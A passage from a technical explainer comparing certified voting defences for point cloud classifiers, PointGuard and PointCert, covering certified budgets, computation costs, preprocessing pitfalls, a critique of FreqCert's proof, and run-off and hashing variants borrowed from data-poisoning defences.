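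| Data | Disjoint groups with a run-off | Disjoint groups, simple vote | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 13 pixels | 11 pixels | 10 pixels |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12 pixels | 9 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Weather (temperatures) | not applicable | 4 features | 1 feature |
| Ames (house prices) | not applicable | 3 features | 1 feature |

The headline results of 13 against 10 and 12 against 10 use a run-off, in which all the models choose between the two leading labels in a second round. With a simple one-round vote like PointCert's, disjoint groups were ahead by one pixel on CIFAR10 and behind by one on MNIST.

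With both methods set to a median certificate of 10 pixels, disjoint groups labelled 75.0% of CIFAR10 images correctly, compared with 64.7% for random selections. On MNIST the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%.

This comparison is better designed than the one on point clouds, and it shows that disjoint groups can compete with random ones when both are well tuned. But several of the disjoint groups' advantages don't carry over to point clouds.

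Pixels have fixed positions, so changing one affects a single group and counts once, whereas moving a point usually changes two hashed subsets.

Fixed positions also make it worthwhile to train a separate model for each group. The model for group 7 always receives the same pixel positions, so it can specialize in them. Subset 167 of one airplane doesn't correspond to the same part of the object as subset 167 of another, because the hash assigns points to subsets without regard to where they are on the object. PointCert therefore uses the same network for all subsets, as PointGuard does.

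Hammoudeh and Lowd could also choose which pixels went into each group. Spreading each group's pixels evenly across the image, instead of choosing them at random, raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR10 and up to 11.9 on MNIST. PointCert can't space its points evenly in this way because each point's subset must depend only on its own coordinates.

The large differences on tabular data come partly from the models. The disjoint groups used decision trees, which usually do well on tabular data, while random selection used linear models because it doesn't work with trees. When Hammoudeh and Lowd used linear models for both, disjoint groups still had the larger median certificates.

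### No later comparison on point clouds

The 2023 experiment still appears to be the only published direct comparison of PointGuard and PointCert. Zhou and colleagues discuss both methods in their 2025 paper, but certify a distance instead of a number of points and compare their certificates only with Gaussian smoothing. In its survey of earlier work, *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) cites PointGuard as its example of a certified defence. Neither paper reruns PointGuard with smaller subsets against PointCert.

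## What do the votes cost in accuracy and computation?

Users of either method must choose how many points go into each subset. Smaller subsets give a larger budget for the same vote margin, but they are harder to classify. The margin therefore shrinks, and more clouds get the wrong label even without an attack.

### How small should the subsets be?

In *Learning to Sample*, Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) measured how accurately PointNet classifies small random subsets of 1,024-point ModelNet40 clouds, training and testing a separate network for each of several subset sizes. They weren't studying attacks, but their results are useful here because accuracy on one random subset per cloud estimates the average share of votes that the correct label would get.

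The table uses those shares and the two theorems to calculate budgets for a 10,000-point cloud of average difficulty. As with the chair, the runner-up gets half of the wrong votes. The calculations ignore sampling error and differences in the sizes of hashed subsets.

| Points per subset | Correct label's share of votes | Margin | Modified points certified, random subsampling | Modified points certified, hashed partitioning |
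|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 86.6% | 0.80 | 19 | 7 |
| 128 | 86.2% | 0.79 | 39 | 15 |
| 64 | 81.5% | 0.72 | 69 | 28 |
| 32 | 77.0% | 0.66 | 123 | 51 |
| 16 | 65.8% | 0.49 | 172 | 76 |
| 8 | 45.8% | 0.19 | 121 | 58 |

Reducing the subset size from 256 points to 128 barely lowers accuracy and doubles the budgets. Each further halving gains less, and going from 16 points to 8 lowers the budgets because the margin falls by more than half. PointGuard's default of 16 is the best of these sizes for this imaginary cloud, and PointCert's average of 25 is close to it. Even smaller subsets could work well for an easy airplane, while an ambiguous table might need larger ones, so no single size is best for a whole test set.

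Liu and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied k. With a smaller k, PointGuard's certified accuracy starts lower at r = 0 but falls to zero more slowly as r grows. Zhang and colleagues ran PointCert with m = 200, 400, 600 and 800, which gives subsets of about 50, 25, 17 and 12 points. Fewer subsets gave higher clean accuracy, but certified accuracy reached zero sooner because even a unanimous vote can't certify more than m/2 added points, which is 100 at m = 200 and 400 at m = 800.

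Voting recovers much of the accuracy lost by classifying small subsets. In experiments by Dovrat and colleagues, a network given 16 random points was wrong about a third of the time. Yet Liu and colleagues report that PointGuard with k = 16 is only slightly less accurate than an undefended network when there is no attack. The correct label can win with 45% of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered over several other labels. Such a narrow win counts fully towards clean accuracy, but the prediction is certified against only a few changed points.

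### Why a classifier trained on whole clouds does badly on subsets

The shares in the table come from networks trained on subsets of the same size. A PointNet trained on whole clouds does much worse on very small subsets. In *APSNet*, Ye, Yang and Ji (2022) trained PointNet on whole clouds of 1,024 points, on which it was 90.1% accurate, and then tested it on random subsets.

| Points in the subset | Trained on whole clouds (Ye and colleagues) | Trained on subsets (Dovrat and colleagues) |
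|---|---|---|
| 256 | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| 64 | 78.3% | 81.5% |
| 32 | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| 16 | 25.1% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 8.3% | 45.8% |

The two columns come from different implementations, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little. But at 16 points per subset, training on subsets raises accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

PointNet tolerates moderate thinning. When Qi and colleagues removed a random half of the points, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. PointNet handles very small subsets less well, probably because of how it summarizes a cloud. It keeps the largest value of each of 1,024 features, and Dovrat and colleagues found that in a simplified PointNet about 429 different points supply those values in an average cloud. In a subset of 16 points, those 16 must supply all 1,024 values. Many of the values will then be lower than in any training cloud, and the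 later layers have not been trained to classify such summaries.

Both voting papers therefore train the base classifier on subsets. Liu and colleagues found that PointGuard's certified accuracy was substantially higher with this step than without it. Training on subsets needs no extra labels, because each subset takes the label of the cloud it came from.

However, the new network may classify whole clouds poorly. Dovrat and colleagues trained a PointNet on clouds reduced to 32 well-spaced points. It was 82.2% accurate on clouds of that size but 46.6% accurate on the full 1,024 points. A company that wants both an ordinary classifier and a certified one may have to maintain two networks.

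Choosing better points would also raise accuracy, but the proofs would no longer hold. In tests by Dovrat and colleagues, PointNet's accuracy was 65.8% with 16 random points, 76.7% with 16 points chosen to be as far apart as possible, and 85.6% with 16 points chosen by a second network. Both of the better methods depend on the whole cloud. If every subset consisted of widely spaced points, an attacker could add one point far from the object and expect it to enter almost every subset.

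### When the user cannot retrain the classifier

A small company might buy access to a classifier that a larger company trained, and be unable to change it. Zhang and colleagues call the larger company the provider and the smaller one the customer, and they describe three ways to prepare PointCert's base classifier. In Scenario I, the customer applies the provider's standard classifier directly to hashed subsets. In Scenario II, the provider trains the classifier on hashed subsets. In Scenario III, the provider trains as usual, and the customer adds a point completion network, which estimates the whole object from each subset for the classifier to label.

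The customer trains the completion network without labels, on pairs of a subset and the whole cloud it came from. The usual loss, the Chamfer distance, is the average distance from each output point to the nearest real point plus the average distance from each real point to the nearest output point. But a completed chair can have a small Chamfer distance to the original and still lack the details that the classifier relies on.

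Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which is lower when the classifier labels the completed clouds correctly. The total is

L_p + λ · L_c

where L_p is the Chamfer distance, L_c is the classification loss, and λ sets how much the second counts. They tried λ = 0 and four values from 0.00005 to 0.05, and used 0.0005 as the default. Certified accuracy first rose with λ and then fell. If λ is too small, the classifier mislabels more of the completed clouds, and if it is too large, the completed clouds no longer look much like the real objects.

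The classification loss requires some labelled clouds. By default, the customer has half of the ModelNet40 training set, about 4,900 clouds, with labels for a quarter of them. Certified accuracy rose as the labelled share grew. It also rose when the completion network was pretrained on eight categories of another collection, ShapeNet, which matters for a customer with few clouds.

Training with this loss also requires gradients, which measure how a small change in the completion network's output would affect the classifier's answer. A customer needs a copy of the classifier to compute them directly. One who can only send clouds to the provider and receive predictions would need a great many queries to estimate them by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues instead have this customer train a student model to imitate the classifier. The customer sends in clouds, records the classifier's scores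 for each label, and trains the student to reproduce those scores after dividing them by 20, which makes the differences between labels less extreme. The customer then uses the student to compute the gradients.

Certified accuracy with the student was similar to that with full access to the original classifier, and it stayed high when the two had different architectures. But this method needs the classifier's numerical scores, so it wouldn't work unchanged with a service that returns only a label.

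None of this weakens the certificate, because a completion network followed by a classifier is itself a base classifier. Like rescaling, though, completion has to happen after the split.

Scenario II outperformed Scenario III with less training data. In Scenario II, the provider used only half of the training set, while Scenario III used that half for the classifier and the other half for the completion network. Completion is therefore mainly useful to someone who can't retrain the classifier.

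It is probably also slower, because the classifier has to label 400 completed objects instead of 400 sparse subsets. If each completed object had 1,024 points, the classifier would process about 410,000 points, 41 times as many as in Scenario II. The completion network would add further computation.

### Counting passes and points

By default, PointGuard runs the base classifier 10,000 times on 16 points each, so it processes 160,000 points per cloud. PointCert runs it 400 times on about 25 points each. That totals 10,000 points, the size of the original cloud, because each point belongs to exactly one subset.

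PointNet's computation grows in proportion to the number of points. Dovrat and colleagues count 440 million multiplications for 1,024 points and 7 million for 16. At that rate, for a cloud of 10,000 points, PointGuard needs about 70 billion multiplications and PointCert about 4.3 billion. An ordinary pass over the cloud takes about as many as PointCert, so hashing adds almost nothing to the arithmetic. PointGuard's total doesn't depend on the size of the cloud, so it is about 16 times that of an ordinary pass for 10,000 points and about 78 times for the 2,048-point clouds in its own experiments.

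Running times may differ less than these counts do. Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert takes less than 0.51 seconds per cloud, which they attribute to the small subsets. But Qi and colleagues' PointNet processed more than a million points per second on a graphics card of its day, and at that speed 10,000 points would take a hundredth of a second. Most of the half second may therefore be overhead, perhaps from handling 400 subsets of different sizes. PointGuard's subsets are all the same size, so a graphics card can easily process many of them together. Nobody seems to have published times for both methods on the same machine.

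Half a second per cloud is too slow for some of the uses both papers discuss. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 7 metres in that time, and its software has to label more than one object. However, a test set of 2,468 clouds would take only about 20 minutes.

### A label alone costs less than a certificate

Calculating the certificate from the vote counts takes almost no computation. PointCert needs one subtraction and one division. PointGuard already calculates the bounds on the vote shares to decide whether to abstain, so the certificate adds only the binary search.

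A user who wants only the label needs fewer votes. For the chair, 100 random subsets would usually be enough. If the classifier labels 80 of them chair and 10 sofa, the lower bound for chair is about 0.58 and the upper bound for sofa about 0.29, so PointGuard outputs chair after processing 2,500 points, a quarter of the cloud. The user must choose the number of votes in advance, because drawing more until the bounds separate would raise the error probability above α.

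PointCert can also stop early without changing its label. If chair gets 80% of the votes and sofa 10% throughout the count, then after about 236 of the 400 subsets, chair leads by more than the number of subsets left. Computing the full budget still requires all 400 votes.

### Equal passes

In the budget comparison for the chair, PointGuard had 10,000 votes and PointCert had 400. A fairer test gives both the same amount of computation. With N = 400 and k = 25, PointGuard processes 10,000 points, the same number as PointCert.

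A smaller sample leaves more uncertainty about the true vote shares. If 320 of the 400 sampled subsets vote chair and 40 vote sofa, chair's lower bound is about 0.70 and sofa's upper bound is about 0.18. The margin falls from 0.70 to about 0.51, and the modification budget falls to about 118 points. The figures in this table are approximate calculations from the theorems with α = 0.0001 and 40 labels, not measurements.

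| Method | Passes | Points processed | Margin used in the certificate | Modified points certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCert | 400 | 10,000 | 0.70 | 70 |
| PointGuard | 400 | 10,000 | 0.51 | 118 |
| PointGuard | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.59 | 138 |
| PointGuard | 5,000 | 125,000 | 0.65 | 156 |
| PointGuard | 10,000 | 250,000 | 0.67 | 160 |

With equal computation, random subsampling still certifies 48 more modified points than hashing. It also certifies more added points (about 167 versus 140) and more deleted points (about 284 versus 140). Going from 5,000 to 10,000 passes adds only about four modified points, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that certified accuracy hardly depends on N once N is large.

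However, the chair is an easy case. With 400 votes, each bound can be 10 percentage points or more away from the measured share, and this gap matters most when the vote is close. By a rough calculation, PointCert certifies more modified points than a 400-vote PointGuard whenever the winner leads by less than about 40 percentage points.

PointGuard would also abstain whenever the lead was below roughly 20 points, while PointCert would still output a label. If as few correct predictions are near a tie as the 2021 results suggest, abstentions would lower PointGuard's clean accuracy by about 8 points with 400 votes and about 2 points with 10,000. The extra votes therefore help more on ambiguous clouds than on the chair.

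### When most of the points disappear

PointGuard's subsets keep k points however many the attacker deletes, an advantage that PointCert could not gain from extra computation. This is why PointGuard did better than PointCert in Zhang and colleagues' deletion experiment. After 7,000 of 10,000 points are deleted, PointCert's hashed subsets average 7.5 points instead of 25.

Dovrat and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each sample size, but accuracy still fell from 77.0% with 32 random points to 45.8% with 8. PointCert's network trained mostly on subsets of 15 to 35 points, so it would probably be less than 45.8% accurate on subsets of 7 or 8.

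PointGuard's lead in this experiment is also due to its large subsets (k = 256). With k = 25, its subsets would still have been full, but its accuracy would have been lower. Neither certificate covers anywhere near 7,000 deletions at these settings, so the result measures accuracy under one particular attack. Zhang and colleagues also report that every method did much better against deletion than against other attacks of the same size, and conclude that current deletion attacks are weak.

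PointCert can't solve the problem by using fewer subsets for smaller clouds. An attacker could then push a cloud across a size threshold by adding or deleting one point, and the change in the number of subsets would move almost all the other points to different subsets. Deleting random points from the training clouds before hashing them would leave the certificate intact and let the base classifier also learn from very small subsets.

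Clouds can also be sparse without any attack, for example when a lidar scanner detects a distant pedestrian. With 1,024 points and m = 400, hashed subsets have fewer than three points on average, and Dovrat and colleagues' PointNet was only 26.9% accurate with four points. Restoring the average to 25 points would mean reducing the number of subsets to about 41, and even a unanimous vote among 41 certifies at most 10 modified points. PointGuard with k = 25 needs no adjustment for such a cloud and can certify at most about 27 modified points.

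## Which changes to a point cloud do these certificates leave out?

Both certificates count the points that change, regardless of how far each one moves, so they leave out tiny shifts of the whole cloud. If an attacker moves every point of the chair by about a hundred-thousandth of the chair's width, nobody could see the difference. But every point counts as changed, so the perturbation size is 10,000, while the chair's largest budget under either method is 469.

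### Why the label would usually survive a tiny shift

With random subsampling, each subset still contains almost the same shape after the shift. The vote changes only if the tiny movements change the base classifier's predictions, which is unlikely unless the attacker designed them to do so.

With hashing, every coordinate becomes a new string, so nearly every point moves to a new subset. Only about 25 of the 10,000 points stay in the same subset by chance. PointCert therefore takes votes from 400 subsets whose points are almost entirely new. Each subset still has about 25 points scattered over the same chair, so the base classifier should label about 80% of the subsets chair. If the votes are independent and follow the shares in the example, chair's lead of 280 votes has a standard deviation of about 13, so chair would almost certainly win again.

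That assumes the shift is accidental. An attacker who knows the hash can choose which subset each point goes into. With six decimal places, a point has 9,261 possible positions if each coordinate can move by up to 0.00001, and at least one of them almost certainly hashes to the subset the attacker wants. The attacker could put a single point in each of 300 subsets and the other 9,700 points in the remaining 100. A single point has no shape, so the classifier would probably mislabel most of those 300 subsets. This attack needs no knowledge of the network, and it doesn't work against PointGuard, which draws its subsets without regard to coordinates. Zhang and colleagues' modification attack didn't test this, because it chooses points by their effect on the network, not by their hashes.

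Rounding would give some protection. Suppose PointCert rounded every coordinate to the nearest 0.01 and used the rounded values for both the hash and the classifier. A shift of up to 0.00001 in each coordinate could change the rounded values only of points close to a rounding boundary, about 60 of the chair's 10,000. That is within the modification budget of 70, so the certificate would hold. A coarser grid would cover larger shifts but blur the object. If a flat seat lay on a rounding boundary, a small shift could change thousands of points.

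### Rotating the whole cloud

A rotation moves every point that isn't on the axis, so turning the chair by 1° also counts as about 10,000 modifications. Other methods do certify rotations. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* introduces a verifier that bounds the network's output over a range of angles, and certifies 95.7% of clouds against rotations of up to 60° in either direction.

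Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *3DeformRS*, classify many copies of a cloud, each rotated by a random angle, and take a vote. On ModelNet40, the average certified rotation about one axis was 2.64 radians (about 151°) for a PointNet trained on rotated clouds. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, it was 0.30 radians (about 17°) for a PointNet not trained on rotated clouds.

Gaussian smoothing of the coordinates handles rotation poorly, because it certifies only changes whose total displacement (the length of the change to all coordinates taken together) is within a certified radius. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses 10,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001. With those settings and σ = 0.1, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.32, but rotating an average ModelNet40 cloud by 2° produces a total displacement of roughly 0.5.

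That paper's remedy is a base classifier whose output provably doesn't depend on rotation. One version centres the cloud, finds its principal axes, runs PointNet on every pose those axes allow, and averages the results. The certificate then only has to cover the part of an attack that a rotation wouldn't undo.

PointGuard could use the same remedy. If the base classifier ignores rotation, every subset of the rotated chair gets the same label as before, so the vote shares don't change. The budget of 170 modified points would then also cover an attacker who modifies 170 points and turns the chair upside down. This follows from the theorem, though Liu and colleagues didn't test it. The remedy fails for PointCert because rotation changes the hashes, which determine how the points are grouped. Turning each cloud to a standard pose before hashing wouldn't help either, because a few added points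 could change the pose.

### Unchanged points have to reach the subsets unchanged

Both theorems depend on the points that the original and attacked clouds share. In each theorem, the "cloud" is the one the program splits into subsets. A real attacker changes the object or the scan earlier, and the software usually prepares the cloud before splitting it. If that preparation uses the whole cloud, one changed point can alter all the others.

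Rescaling the whole cloud, already a problem for hashing, can also undermine PointGuard's certificate. Suppose the program subtracts the average of all the points and then divides by the largest distance from the centre, so that every object fits in a ball of radius 1. The chair already fits, and the attacker adds one point 100 units away along the x-axis. The average moves by about 0.01, and the largest distance becomes 99.99. An untouched point at (0.12, −0.40, 0.60) moves to about (0.0011, −0.0040, 0.0060). The other original points move in the same way, so the original and attacked clouds share no points after rescaling, and one addition becomes a perturbation of size 10,001.

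With PointGuard, 99.75% of the possible subsets still don't contain the distant point, but the chair in them is now a hundredth of its former size. A network trained on full-sized chairs could mislabel nearly all of these subsets. If the base classifier centres and scales each subset again, the chair returns to its former size and position, apart from rounding errors, and PointGuard's proof holds.

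With PointCert, scaling each subset afterwards restores the chair's size but not the old subsets, because the program has already hashed the altered coordinates. The vote is again taken over new subsets. The label "chair" would still win, but the correct label for a less clear-cut object, such as a table, might not. Suppose "table" leads by 20 votes, which certifies it against 10 added points, and that this is also its average lead over all possible splits. By a rough calculation, about one new split in eight would produce a different winner. An attacker could try a handful of positions for the distant point and change the label by adding only that point.

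The safe order for both methods is to split the raw coordinates first and then centre and scale each subset. This lowers accuracy somewhat, because the average of 25 random points is typically about a tenth of the object's radius away from its true centre. Training the base classifier on subsets prepared the same way should recover much of the lost accuracy.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues state which order they used. Zhang and colleagues describe their clouds as raw, but both groups give 2√3 as the largest distance between two ModelNet40 points, which suggests that the objects were scaled before the experiments. The published percentages still hold for an attacker who changes the scaled clouds. They don't automatically apply to a product that rescales each new scan, and anyone who builds one from PointCert's public code should first check the order of steps in that code.

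### Outliers, resampling and number formats

Removing outliers can do as much damage as scaling. A common rule deletes any point whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is more than one standard deviation above the average for the cloud. If these distances have a bell-shaped distribution in the chair, the rule deletes about 1,600 of its 10,000 points.

Now the attacker adds a point 100 units away. The average rises to 0.03 and the standard deviation to about 1, so the rule deletes only the new point and keeps the 1,600 points it would otherwise have deleted. The subsets are therefore built from a cloud with 1,600 additional points, far more than either method's certificate covers, even though the clean-up removes the attacker's only point. Applying the rule within each subset avoids this.

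Many programs also reduce every cloud to a fixed number of points. Two independent random selections of 2,048 points from the same 10,000 share only about 420, so repeating the selection counts as more than 1,600 modifications. PointGuard doesn't need this step, since it can draw its small subsets from the full cloud. PointCert could thin a cloud safely by keeping only points whose coordinates have a second hash below a fixed value, because adding a point would then never remove another.

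Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by using full clouds, but they keep at most 10,000 points of each ScanObjectNN object and don't describe how they choose those points. If a cloud is already at that limit, an added point may displace one other point or thousands, depending on the selection rule.

PointCert's hash also depends on how the program writes numbers. The value 0.1, stored at single precision and then printed at double precision, becomes 0.10000000149011612, which has an unrelated hash. This is harmless if the program always uses the same format, but some numerical software chooses one format for a whole table based on its values. An attacker could then add a point with an extreme coordinate and change how the program writes all the others. Zhang and colleagues don't specify a format. Fixing the number of decimal places in advance would prevent this attack.

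### FreqCert, a vote designed for small shifts

Zhou and colleagues designed a voting method, FreqCert, for attacks that move many points slightly. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes the resulting graph's natural patterns of variation. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the object, while high-frequency ones change between neighbouring points. FreqCert keeps the 128 lowest frequencies and finds the one at which each point responds most strongly.

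It then divides the frequencies into 32 bands and draws 128 points for each band, favouring points whose dominant frequency is near the band's centre. The base classifier labels each of these 32 overlapping subsets, and the most common label is the final prediction. The idea is that a small shift almost always changes a point's hash but should rarely change its dominant frequency.

On ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, Zhou and colleagues report certificates for total displacements up to about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for Gaussian smoothing. If every point moves the same distance, a total displacement of 0.12 means each point moves about 0.004.

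The certificate depends on this radius:

R = (Δλ · √K / 8) · √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₍ₚ₊₁₎²)

K is the number of frequencies, Δλ is a gap between neighbouring frequencies, and the g's are the smallest distances between points' dominant frequencies and the band centres. The number p is how many points can change bands before half the subsets might be affected.

The proof, which appears only in the extended version of the paper, has serious gaps. It doesn't account for the random draw. Zhou and colleagues argue that a small enough shift leaves every dominant frequency, and therefore every subset, unchanged. But unchanged frequencies preserve only the probabilities of the draw, and a fresh draw would select different points even from an untouched cloud. PointGuard accounts for this randomness with bounds on the vote shares and an error probability, but FreqCert has neither. A fixed random seed would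 make the draw repeatable, as long as the attacker doesn't reorder the points.

Even with identical draws, the points in each subset have moved, so the base classifier receives 32 new inputs and could change its label for every one. FreqCert is supposed to withstand this attack, but the proof does not limit how the classifier responds to it.

The radius doesn't depend on the vote count either. It allows 15 of the 32 subsets to change, which is safe if all 32 originally voted for the same class. If only 20 had voted for chair, 15 changes could leave chair with five votes.

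The proof also contains algebra mistakes. √K moves from the denominator to the numerator between two lines, which makes the radius 64 times too large when K is 128. Another step requires 2x + x² to be less than x/2 for small positive x, which is never true. If the experiments used the printed factor, correcting the first mistake alone would reduce 0.12 to about 0.002.

The figure of 0.02 for Gaussian smoothing also looks too low. Pérez and colleagues also smoothed ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points with Gaussian noise, and their average certified displacement was between 0.07 and 0.10 for four networks. Zhou and colleagues used σ = 0.5, and at that setting a label needs only about 60% of the noisy votes to certify 0.12. Their smoothed classifier certified almost nothing, perhaps because they hadn't trained it on noisy clouds. Liu and colleagues used the same σ and got clean accuracy similar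 to PointGuard's.

Even without a proof, FreqCert may still be a useful defence. Under an attack with a total displacement of 1.25, its accuracy with PointNet was 78.9%, compared with 74.8% for DUP-Net and 74.1% for IF-Defense, which projects points back onto an estimated surface.

Zhou and colleagues don't compare FreqCert with PointGuard or PointCert. Comparing certificates wouldn't be useful, because PointGuard and PointCert certify nothing once every point has moved. Running the same attack against all three would be more informative, because it would show how often votes on ordinary subsets stay the same under small shifts that PointGuard and PointCert don't certify.

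## Could other voting or hashing rules certify more points?

Researchers who defend training data have improved on the simple vote over hashed subsets. Run-off election changes how the votes are counted, while hash bagging and finite aggregation let the subsets overlap. The papers that propose these rules test them on images and tabular data, not point clouds, so the point cloud budgets here are calculated from their theorems.

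The chair is an easy case, with 320 of its 400 hashed subsets voting chair and 40 voting sofa. A desk is a harder case, with 160 subsets voting desk, 100 table, 60 dresser and 80 something else. PointCert certifies the desk against 30 added or deleted points, or 15 modified ones.

### A run-off between the top two labels

In a simple vote, the 140 subsets that vote for neither desk nor table add nothing to desk's lead over table. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) use those votes by holding two rounds. The first is an ordinary vote that picks the top two labels. In the second, every subset votes for whichever of the two the base classifier scored higher, even if the subset voted for a third label in the first round.

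If the 140 subsets split in the same proportion as the first-choice votes, 86 prefer desk and 54 prefer table. Desk then wins the run-off by 246 to 154, so its lead grows from 60 votes to 92.

For table, the runner-up, to beat desk in the second round, an attacker has to change the votes of 47 subsets. The attacker could instead put dresser in the run-off in table's place, which requires switching only 20 subsets from table to dresser, but dresser would then also have to beat desk head to head.

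The attacker could instead eliminate desk in the first round, which requires two rivals to overtake it. For table and dresser to do so, the attacker must switch a total of 54 votes.

To write the certificate, let V(a,b) be the number of first-round votes for a minus the number for b. Let W(a,b) be the number of subsets that score a above b minus the number that score b above a. Both are reduced by 1 if b wins ties against a. If y is the winner and s the other finalist, then in the form that Hammoudeh and Lowd use, the label survives as long as the number of altered subsets is no larger than either of these:

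second round: the minimum over rivals l of max(⌊V(s,l)/2⌋, ⌊W(y,l)/2⌋)

first round: the minimum over pairs of rivals l and l′ of D(V(y,l), V(y,l′))

The brackets mean rounding down, and V(s,l) is 0 when l is s itself. The second-round line has a maximum because a rival must both reach the run-off and win it. D comes from a recursion:

D(u,v) = 1 + min(D(u−2,v−1), D(u−1,v−2))

The recursion for D(u, v) stops at 0 once u and v are both at most 1, except that D(1,1) is 1. It works this way because a vote that switches from y to l cuts y's lead over l by two and its lead over l′ by one.

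For the desk, the second-round limit is 46 subsets and the first-round limit is 53, so the budget is 46 added or deleted points. A moved point can still alter two subsets, so the modification budget is 23. This assumes that no other label has a smaller head-to-head gap to desk than table does. If dresser trailed desk by only 60 votes head to head, the budget would drop to 30, the same as without the run-off.

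Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example with four voters and three labels (0, 1 and 2). Label 0 has two votes and the others have one each. In a simple vote, the budget is 0, because if one voter switches from label 0 to label 1, label 1 wins by two votes to one.

With a run-off, label 0 beats either rival by three votes to one. After the same switch, label 1 has two first-round votes and labels 0 and 2 have one each. Label 0 wins the tie for second place because it has the lower number. The run-off then ties at two votes each, and label 0 wins that tie as well. No other single switch defeats label 0, so the budget rises from 0 to 1. If the voters were hashed subsets of a point cloud, a budget of 1 would certify the label against one added or deleted point, but still not against a modified point.

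The possible gain is smaller for the chair, since only 40 subsets vote for neither chair nor sofa. If those 40 split eight to one for chair, as the first-choice votes do, the budget would rise from 140 to 156 added points, and from 70 to 78 modified points. If all 40 went to sofa, the budget would fall to 120 added points.

A run-off can also change the prediction. If table scored higher on more than 100 of the desk's 140 undecided subsets, table would win. Rezaei and colleagues found that clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly, while certified accuracy rose most at large budgets. The gain in certified accuracy over a simple vote on the same hashed training sets was up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on a set of German traffic signs.

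Their largest improvements came mostly from training up to 32 networks on each hashed training set, with different random seeds, and averaging the scores, as an anonymous reviewer had suggested. With 50 training sets and 20 changed images, averaging and a run-off together certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10, compared with 19.9% for finite aggregation with the same number of networks. The run-off itself contributed at most 3.7 percentage points.

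Both ideas carry over to PointCert. The run-off's proof still holds when all subsets share one base classifier, and the hash stays the same. The base classifier has to provide scores and not just a label, which PointNet does. Several PointNets with averaged scores count as one base classifier, so the certificate holds for them too. Averaging would probably help less than it did on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 network had only about 1,000 training images, so its errors probably depended heavily on the seed, whereas PointCert's single network trains on subsets of every training cloud.

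PointGuard could also use a run-off. Rezaei and colleagues leave sampled votes to future work, but the counting looks straightforward. With the eight-to-one split, the chair's exact modification budget would rise from 170 to about 195, before allowing for sampling error in the head-to-head shares.

### Several hash functions

One obstacle to making PointGuard deterministic is that an attacker could look for positions that put a new point in unusually many subsets. Hash bagging, from *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, removes this obstacle by fixing the number of subsets each new point enters.

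The method uses one hash function to split the data into as many disjoint subsets as the chosen subset size allows. If the user wants more subsets, it splits the same data again with a second hash function, then a third, and so on. The paper illustrates this with six training examples and subsets of three. The first function puts examples with even hash values in one subset and those with odd values in another. A third subset contains the examples with even values under the second function.

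For the chair, 25 hash functions would give 10,000 subsets, as many as PointGuard draws, with about 25 points in each. Every point would be in exactly 25 subsets, wherever the attacker put it. Unlike PointGuard with a fixed seed, this gives a useful deterministic certificate.

But the budget doesn't grow. With h hash functions, an added point can alter h subsets, one per function, and a moved point can alter 2h. The certified budget is therefore

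(total lead over the closest rival) / (2τh), rounded down

where τ is the impact factor and the lead includes the tie correction. If chair leads by 280 votes under each of 25 functions, its total lead is 7,000, and dividing by 50 gives 140 added points, exactly as before. The extra functions multiply the lead and the damage per point equally.

Averaging over more hash functions makes the lead vary less. Under a single hash function, chair's lead has a standard deviation of about 13 votes if the subsets vote independently, which is equivalent to between six and seven added points. Averaging over 25 functions cuts this to about 1.3 points. It slightly raises the lead for clouds that had an unlucky split and slightly lowers it for those that had a lucky one. Labels with a narrow average lead become less likely to lose by chance, which should raise clean accuracy slightly.

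The paper's experiments are consistent with this calculation. On two tabular datasets, one about bank customers and one about electricity prices, 40 classifiers built with two hash functions were about as robust as 20 built with one. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified robustness was highest when one hash function used each example exactly once, and it declined slightly with more hash functions.

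The reported gain over random bagging comes from the hashing itself. With 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and an attack budget of five, the ordinary certificate guaranteed correct labels for 5,396 of 10,000 test images with hashed subsets and 1,876 with random ones. At a budget of ten, the counts were 4,571 and zero. Those random subsets were fixed in advance, whereas PointGuard draws new ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about PointGuard.

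The certificate is also conservative because it is calculated as if each changed point lands, under every function, in a chair subset that no other changed point affects. This is plausible for added points. With ten functions, an attacker who knows them would need about 3,000 tries to find a suitable position even for the last of the 140 points. An attacker who deletes points can only choose among the existing 10,000, and may not find 140 that fit so well. A certificate that checked which subsets each point is in could therefore cover more deletions, but finding the worst group of points exactly is a covering problem that becomes impractical as it grows.

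The paper's other contribution, a "collective" certificate, doesn't apply here because an attacker can alter each point cloud separately. The certificate relies on an attacker having to use the same training set changes against every test image, since changes that spoil one prediction may not spoil another.

### Splitting finely and reusing the pieces

Finite aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, also puts each item in several subsets, but its certificate is computed from those particular subsets' votes. To apply it to a cloud, a program would hash the points into md small pieces instead of m subsets. It would then build md overlapping subsets, each containing d pieces, with each piece used in d subsets. With m = 400 and d = 4, the chair would have 1,600 pieces of about six points and 1,600 subsets of about 25.

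A piece's number alone determines which subsets receive it. The paper's method draws d offsets once, with a fixed seed, and adds each to that number, wrapping around to zero after the last subset. The offsets don't depend on the cloud, so an added point changes exactly d subsets.

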